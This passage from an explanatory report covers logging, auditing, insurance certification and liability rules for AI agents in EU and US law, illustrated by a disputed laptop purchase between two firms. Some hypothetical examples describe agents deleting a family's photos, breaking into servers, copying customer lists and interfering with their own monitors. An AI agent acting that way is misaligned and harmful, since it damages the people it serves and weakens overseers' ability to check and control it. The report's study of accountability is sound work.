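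If responsibility is shared in this way, the work of keeping records coherent has to be shared too. For the laptop purchase, the harness's developer could make every message carry the task's identifier. Firm A would have to leave that feature on, the cloud platform would have to pass the identifier along unchanged, and firm B would have to store it. If any of the four failed to do its part, the trail would break, and the others might not notice until there was a dispute. A contract between the firms could assign these jobs, but firm A has no contract with most of the open-source developers whose code it runs.

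The Singapore Consensus doesn't bind anyone either. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a scientific consensus, not a policy document. They find that some of the ten principles already have tools that work across companies, while practices for groups of agents and their supply chains are still at the research stage.

### Auditing a developer and monitoring an agent

American proposals have focused on outside audits of AI developers. Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which will require such audits for large developers from January 2028.

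The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers' models, and would have given certified developers some protection in court. The 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would have regulated auditors by requiring them to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law required, and by letting the public report misconduct to the agency. Legislators often rewrite bills heavily, so these versions should not be taken as current law.

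Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026 with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a signatory that dismissed its auditor would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord.

An audit of a developer examines how the company works, and might check whether it tested a model before release, whether it followed its own safety rules, and whether staff reported incidents. Monitoring an agent produces evidence of particular actions. If an auditor confirmed that the developer of firm A's model has excellent procedures, firm B still wouldn't know how many laptops the agent ordered, and a complete record of the order wouldn't show whether the developer had tested the model for deception.

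The laws also cover different companies. Illinois regulates large developers, but firm A only uses an AI model, so neither SB 315 nor the accord would require firm A to show its logs to an outsider. Even for a developer, a yearly audit could miss an agent that broke into another company's servers in March if nobody had kept that month's records.

Auditing one developer could improve many firms' logs at once. The coding harness SWE-agent, for example, dropped some of its model's rejected replies from its logs wherever it was used. If auditors compared a developer's harness logs with a second record of a few hundred test runs, they could find such a flaw before thousands of customers relied on the logs. Those customers would not have to show the auditors anything.

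### Fixing a format now or waiting

The main reason to settle on a log format soon is the EU's deadline of December 2027. Companies with high-risk agents have about a year until then, and they need time to build and test logging software. The EU has already postponed its rules once, partly because standards were late. More competing formats are appearing, and a firm that picks the wrong one may have to rebuild its system.

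The drafts' mistakes are a good reason to wait before making either design a standard. Stone's hash leaves an action's inputs unprotected, and Emirdag's redaction receipts can reveal short values.

Sharif's method for deleting personal data lets a bank erase a customer's details and keep the rest of its log checkable, but the bank could also use it to hide an embarrassing record. When a firm deletes a record, it leaves a "tombstone" with the record's ID, the reason for deletion and the original fingerprint. The next record's link no longer matches what is left, so the checking software accepts the stored fingerprint instead. The bank could give privacy as the reason for deleting the embarrassing record, and a reader would see that a record had gone but not what it had contained.

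A standard that fixed today's usual log fields might also go years without recording evidence of oversight, such as what the manager saw before clicking. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems do high-risk work together, and that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercises.

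The layout of a log is probably the least urgent part to standardise. A conversion program, or an AI model under supervision, can turn one company's date format or field names into another's, but neither can recover a quantity that the harness never saved or create an independent record months after the event. Regulators could therefore set requirements now for what logs must contain and who must write them, and allow competing formats for longer.

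Two of Zhao's proposals would be a sensible start. The first is that each approval should be tied to the exact details it covers, such as fifty laptops at $1,000 each. The second is that any organisation deploying an agent should name a second record-keeper for each kind of consequential action, such as a bank for payments or a mail gateway for emails, and routinely compare its records with the agent's. To protect privacy, the second record would contain only the fields needed for the comparison.

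### Two firms and a stranger

To become an Internet Standard, the IETF's most mature level, a specification needs at least two independent implementations that work together, along with widespread use. For agent records, two firms' programs should be able to read each other's files, and someone with no connection to either firm should also be able to work out from those files what happened.

Suppose two firms run 1,000 purchases between their agents, using harnesses and logging software from different suppliers. Researchers secretly introduce faults into 50 of the purchases, such as a changed quantity, a lost message or an approval for the wrong price. They give a third party both logs and the text of the standard. The researchers count how many purchases the third party matches correctly, how many faults it finds, how many accurate records it wrongly flags, and how often it has to ask one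 of the firms what an entry means. Frequent questions would suggest that the standard is too vague, even if the third party's final answers were right.

The same third party should also try to match the two firms' ordinary logs. If it does almost as well with them, a new format adds little. If it fails mostly because the ordinary logs lack quantities or approvals, regulators should require those fields before debating the format.

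A task's identifier is more likely to be lost when more organisations handle the task. If each of four organisations preserves it 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would preserve it about 81% of the time (0.95<sup>4</sup>). At 99% each, the figure rises to about 96%. A standard that worked well between two firms could therefore still be unreliable for a purchase that also involved a bank and a delivery company.

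Two willing firms could run the first version in a few weeks. If they ran it in the first half of 2027, companies with high-risk agents would still have time to change their logging software before the EU's December deadline.

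## Who is liable when agents cause harm and records are disputed

Firm A's purchasing agent isn't a high-risk system, so the firm can mostly decide how much to record. Its lawyers may well advise it to record less, because records can also help the other side. If firm A had saved an image of the manager's screen showing fifty laptops at $1,000, it would have strong evidence of what it meant to buy, but if the image showed forty at $1,250, firm B would use it against firm A in court.

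Suppose each dispute is worth $100,000 and a court with a full record always decides correctly. Without a full record, the court finds against the operator 30% of the time.

| Operator | Share of disputes in which it is at fault | Expected loss with a record | Expected loss without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Careless | 50% | $50,000 | $30,000 |

Keeping records helps careful operators and hurts careless ones. A careless operator would start keeping them if courts ruled against operators without records more than half the time, or if insurers refused to cover operators without them.

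An operator can rarely escape liability by blaming the software. Nearly every US state has adopted a model law under which two parties' programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The passenger had kept a screenshot of the conversation. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument.

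### European law after the AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for claims that someone's fault led an AI system to cause harm. The directive would also have let courts presume a breach of duty or a causal link unless the defendant showed otherwise. Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* says these presumptions could give claimants a clear advantage.

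The European Commission gave up on its AI liability proposal in February 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The formal withdrawal notice appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Fault-based claims, which can be brought against a careless operator as well as a manufacturer, now depend on each country's own law.

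The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without requiring proof that they were careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date as "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither law, because the old law covers only products from before that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

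The directive wouldn't help either firm in the laptop dispute. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of data they don't use for work. An operator that uses another company's agent isn't a manufacturer, but it can become one by building an agent for its own use, or by substantially modifying one outside the original manufacturer's control and putting it into service.

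Suppose instead that a family asks an AI assistant to free up space on a computer, and it deletes ten years of photographs. The family's claim might go like this:

1. The family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the assistant's message that it had cleared the folder.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also require an understandable presentation, so handing over a million-token transcript might not be enough.
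3. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the assistant was defective.
4. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the loss if the loss is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. It can't rely on a clause in its terms of use that excludes liability to the family.

A manufacturer that hides a log therefore takes a serious risk. But one that never kept a log arguably has nothing to disclose, so the presumption in step 3 may not apply. The family could still try to rely on two other presumptions. A court must presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. A claimant might argue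 that the AI Act's logging duty, which covers only high-risk systems, is such a rule, but a manufacturer could answer that logs don't prevent damage.

The family has three years to sue from when it knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could expire long before that deadline.

American procedure has a similar weakness. A federal judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that should have kept them for a lawsuit, but only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. The rule applies only to records that once existed. HANSARD's readiness profile, in which an operator publishes in advance what it will record, would help because, as Sardianos and colleagues point out, it lets a tribunal distinguish evidence that the operator never arranged to collect from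 evidence that has gone missing.

### An agent's log in an American court

Before a US court considers a record, the party offering it has to authenticate it by showing that it is what they claim it is. Since December 2017, federal courts have accepted a written certificate for this in place of a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of data.

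According to the committee's notes in the U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, people ordinarily verify a copy by its hash. An engineer at firm A could hash both the log on the server and the copy for the court, then certify that the hashes match. But they would also match if an employee had edited the log the week before, so the certificate doesn't replace a custodian's checkpoint.

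According to Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, the certificate should set out the engineer's qualifications, the process the engineer followed and whatever the engineer would have told the court in person. A bare assertion that the log is authentic isn't enough. Firm A has to give firm B advance notice. The judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could find the log authentic, and the jury makes the final decision.

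Authentication leaves most of the laptop dispute open. According to the committee's notes, an opponent can still object that a computer's output is unreliable, or that someone else put the information there. The opponent can also object that the output is hearsay, roughly an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts often treat purely automatic output, such as the time of a connection, as outside the hearsay rule because no person made a statement. But an agent's log also contains the manager's typed request, firm B's offers and text from a model, which are harder to classify.

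The hearsay rule also makes a log easier to use against the firm that wrote it. Firm A's statements in its own log don't count as hearsay when firm B offers them against firm A. To rely on them itself, firm A normally needs an exception, such as the one for routine business records, and the judge can refuse to admit the record if it looks untrustworthy.

Some judges have asked for evidence of accuracy even at the authentication stage. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 on a rule that lets a party authenticate a record by showing that the process behind it produces accurate results. The evidence was admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of them. A court in Mississippi held that the certificates offered weren't enough to authenticate data on a UPS truck's movements because they didn't address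 the system's accuracy. A New York court refused to admit a category of spreadsheets of encrypted messages because the government's certificate didn't establish the spreadsheets' origins or reliability.

Nineteen written opinions, mostly about phones, computers and location data, are weak evidence of how judges will treat agents. Still, an engineer who certifies an agent's log would be wise to explain what the harness leaves out of it. For example, a certificate for a SWE-agent log that didn't mention the discarded replies would be easy to challenge.

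An AI model's analysis of a log could face a stricter test than the log itself. Proposed Rule 707 would cover AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. It would probably apply to GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries of the Hugging Face transcripts, but not to a plain entry showing that a payment went out. The revised version of the rule would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence.

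Critics told the rules committee that the first version of the proposed rule could cover routine evidence such as surveillance footage, and that the cost of experts would favour richer parties. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* also reports that the Justice Department considered the existing rule on experts sufficient. The committee rewrote the proposal in May 2026 and scheduled a session with technical experts for 15 October, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The rule can't take effect before December 2029.

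### Custodians, observers and auditors

Emirdag makes the operator responsible for its agent "in law and contract", and defines custody as holding records without liability for the transactions they describe. This exclusion is reasonable, since a custodian that holds only records of the laptop order shouldn't have to pay for ten missing laptops. But it doesn't cover the custodian's own mistakes, such as losing the log or signing a false receipt, and an Internet-Draft doesn't bind a court. The custodian's contract with firm A might limit firm A's claim to a year's fees. Firm B has no contract with the custodian, so it would probably have to show that the custodian owed it a duty of care.

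An observer faces more legal risk because it sees more. Suppose an observer's relay records firm A's agent copying firm B's customer list, and nobody tells firm B for three months. Courts in common-law countries generally don't require anyone to warn a stranger about harm that a third party is causing. But they may require the observer to warn firm B if it had undertaken to protect the firm, or if the firm had relied on the observer's promise to alert it.

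Like the careless operator, the observer can therefore reduce its risk by knowing less. It can promise only to record, and leave its records unread. A contract can counter this by requiring the observer to check for certain events and report them within, say, 24 hours. The contract also needs to cover sabotage by the agent. Parker and McKinney (2026), in *How Contracts Can Address Agentic AI Monitoring Risk*, ask what a promise of continuous monitoring means if the agent can interfere with the monitor.

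Sellers of monitors that block harmful actions could also face claims under the Product Liability Directive. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must consider its failure to do so. If the family had bought a monitor to stop its assistant deleting files, the monitor's maker might be liable alongside the assistant's. The maker of a program that only records has a better defence, because it never promised to prevent anything.

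Courts have long worried about claims against auditors by people who did not hire them. In 1931 New York's highest court barred a lender from suing a company's accountants for a careless audit but let a fraud claim proceed. Certifiers of products have had less protection. After a French company filled breast implants with industrial silicone, patients sued TÜV Rheinland, which had certified the company's quality system. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that the certifier had no general duty to inspect the implants but had to act on signs of a problem. The court left compensation to national law. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

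The main argument for shielding auditors from liability is that otherwise few would accept the work. Suppose an auditor charges $20,000 and has a 1% chance of missing a fault that leads to a $5 million claim. Its expected cost from claims is $50,000, more than double the fee. Capping its liability at ten times the fee would cut this to $2,000. Auditors who fear a lawsuit may also write vaguer reports.

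On the other side, an auditor that can't be sued has less reason to check carefully, especially if its client chose it. Protecting auditors from lawsuits could also leave a victim with nobody to sue if the operator has gone bankrupt. Capping auditors' liability for honest mistakes, with no protection for those who knowingly certify something false or hide a commercial tie, would largely address both concerns. Victims of a very large loss would still not be fully compensated unless the operator carried insurance.

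### What AIUC-1 and its insurer ask for

Insurance could give the careless operator a reason to keep logs sooner than the courts will. Suppose the operator's policy covers losses only if the operator kept a log. The operator still expects to lose $30,000 per dispute without a log, but the insurer pays if there is one. The operator therefore starts keeping logs, and the insurer raises the premium after learning from them that the operator is at fault in half the disputes.

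The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, launched a certification scheme called AIUC-1 in 2025. Its founder told Fortune (2025) that AI needs something similar to car crash tests, which are carried out by independent bodies rather than carmakers such as Toyota. The scheme has more than 50 controls, with yearly audits and quarterly technical tests. BSI, the British standards company, is one of the auditors.

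Kuan, the developer of halo-record, told Help Net Security that AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logs and that insurers are starting to ask about them. However, an April 2026 copy of the logging control, in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, requires operators to store logs with suitable access controls but lists tamper-evidence and gap detection as supplemental. AIUC revises the scheme every quarter, so a later version may have changed this.

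The typical evidence for the logging requirement is a screenshot of the logging code or settings, though sample entries also count. A screenshot shows that someone switched logging on, but not that the log is complete.

AIUC asks for more detailed records in its *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board. It recommends that financial institutions record each tool call with its parameters and results, the permissions the agent used, and any human approvals. For firm A's order, the parameters would include the number of laptops. Like HANSARD's designers, AIUC wouldn't rely on a model's account of its own reasoning. It also wants institutions to document their right to audit suppliers and to be told about changes. DORA, a 2022 regulation, already requires EU financial firms to have contractual audit rights over their technology suppliers.

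In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser notes that AIUC writes the scheme, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if it certified bad agents, which is a fair point if AIUC bears a large share of the losses. The vendor also picks its auditor and decides which agent to certify. Firm B should therefore check that a certificate covers firm A's purchasing agent, including its current model and tools.

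The two firms could also agree in their contract that if one can't produce its record of a message, the other's signed record is presumed correct. Each would then have a reason to keep good records, whatever an insurer or a court required.

### When several firms' agents cause the harm

The Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim the full amount from any one of several liable companies. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others, with an exception for some small software suppliers. This protects the victim, but the companies still have to work out what each agent contributed to the harm.

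A firm can easily hide its agent's contribution to a harm when several agents could have caused it. Suppose firm A's agent and firm B's agent each post a customer's private address online. Each firm can truthfully say that the address would have become public even without its agent. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this defence "attribution laundering", and they propose a measure to expose it.

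Investigators replay the incident many times, removing one or more agents each time. Let *v*(*S*) be the amount by which removing the group *S* reduces the chance of the harm. If the harm always recurs when nobody is removed, this is the chance that removing the group prevents it. The measure takes the joint effect of all the agents, subtracts the sum of their single effects, and divides by the joint effect:

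*ρ* = (*v*(all) − Σ *v*(*i*)) / *v*(all)

With the two posts, removing both agents prevents the harm but removing only one doesn't, so *ρ* = (1 − 0 − 0) / 1 = 1. Suppose instead that a fraudster receives $50,000 because one agent approves a fake invoice, a second orders the payment and a third releases it. Removing any one of these agents would have stopped the fraud, so *ρ* = (1 − 3) / 1 = −2.

Sardianos and colleagues also divide the joint effect among the agents using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each agent adds across every possible order of joining the group. The last two rows of the table show why both *ρ* and the Shapley value are needed.

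| Situation | Single effects | *ρ* | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, either sufficient | 0, 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Three agents, each necessary | 1, 1, 1 | −2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| One agent responsible, two irrelevant | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Removing the first agent, or both others, prevents the harm | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

A high *ρ* doesn't even show that every agent acted. Suppose firm B's agent was about to post the address, saw that firm A's agent had already done so, and stopped. Without firm A's agent, firm B's would have posted it, so *ρ* is still 1. Investigators can distinguish the two agents by replaying the incident without firm A's agent while holding firm B's to what it did, which was nothing. The harm then doesn't occur. If both agents posted the address, removing one while holding the other to its recorded behaviour still leaves the address online,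 so this test doesn't single out either.

Legal fault depends on things that *ρ* leaves out, such as what each firm could have foreseen, what it had promised and whether it could have intervened. In the invoice fraud, the bank's agent may have followed every rule while the first agent ignored an obvious forgery, yet both agents have the same single effect and the same share. Sardianos and colleagues accept this limit. They assess accountability separately and say the system should produce evidence and "never a verdict". They also cite a study in which no formal measure consistently matched people's judgements of responsibility.

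Nobody has calibrated *ρ* on real incidents. Ordinary backup systems would also score highly, because their designers add spare agents on purpose. Replays may be impossible if a provider has changed or withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In that case, Sardianos and colleagues would make no causal claim.

### Rulings on contested logs

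A few court rulings would settle more than further drafts could. The most useful would come from cases where one side had no log, or where the two sides' records conflicted. Courts would have to decide whether a manufacturer that chose not to record has failed to disclose evidence, whether an operator still has a log at its disposal when a custodian holds it, and whether a certificate for an agent's log must address missing entries. A ruling on a claim against an observer that stayed silent would clarify how far an observer's duty extends.

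Such rulings will be easy to find in Europe, because the directive requires countries to publish final appeal judgments and the Commission to collect them in a public database. They may take years, since a product must go on sale after 8 December 2026 and cause harm, and the resulting case must then go through a trial and an appeal.

Mock trials could give an earlier indication. Researchers could write 100 disputes with known answers and have retired judges decide them, with each dispute randomly assigned to include no log, the operator's own log, a log with a custodian's receipts, or matching records from both firms. They would count wrong verdicts and measure how often operators lost without a log, which was assumed to be 30% of the time in the earlier example. If that rate were above 50%, even the careless operator in that example would be better off keeping a record.
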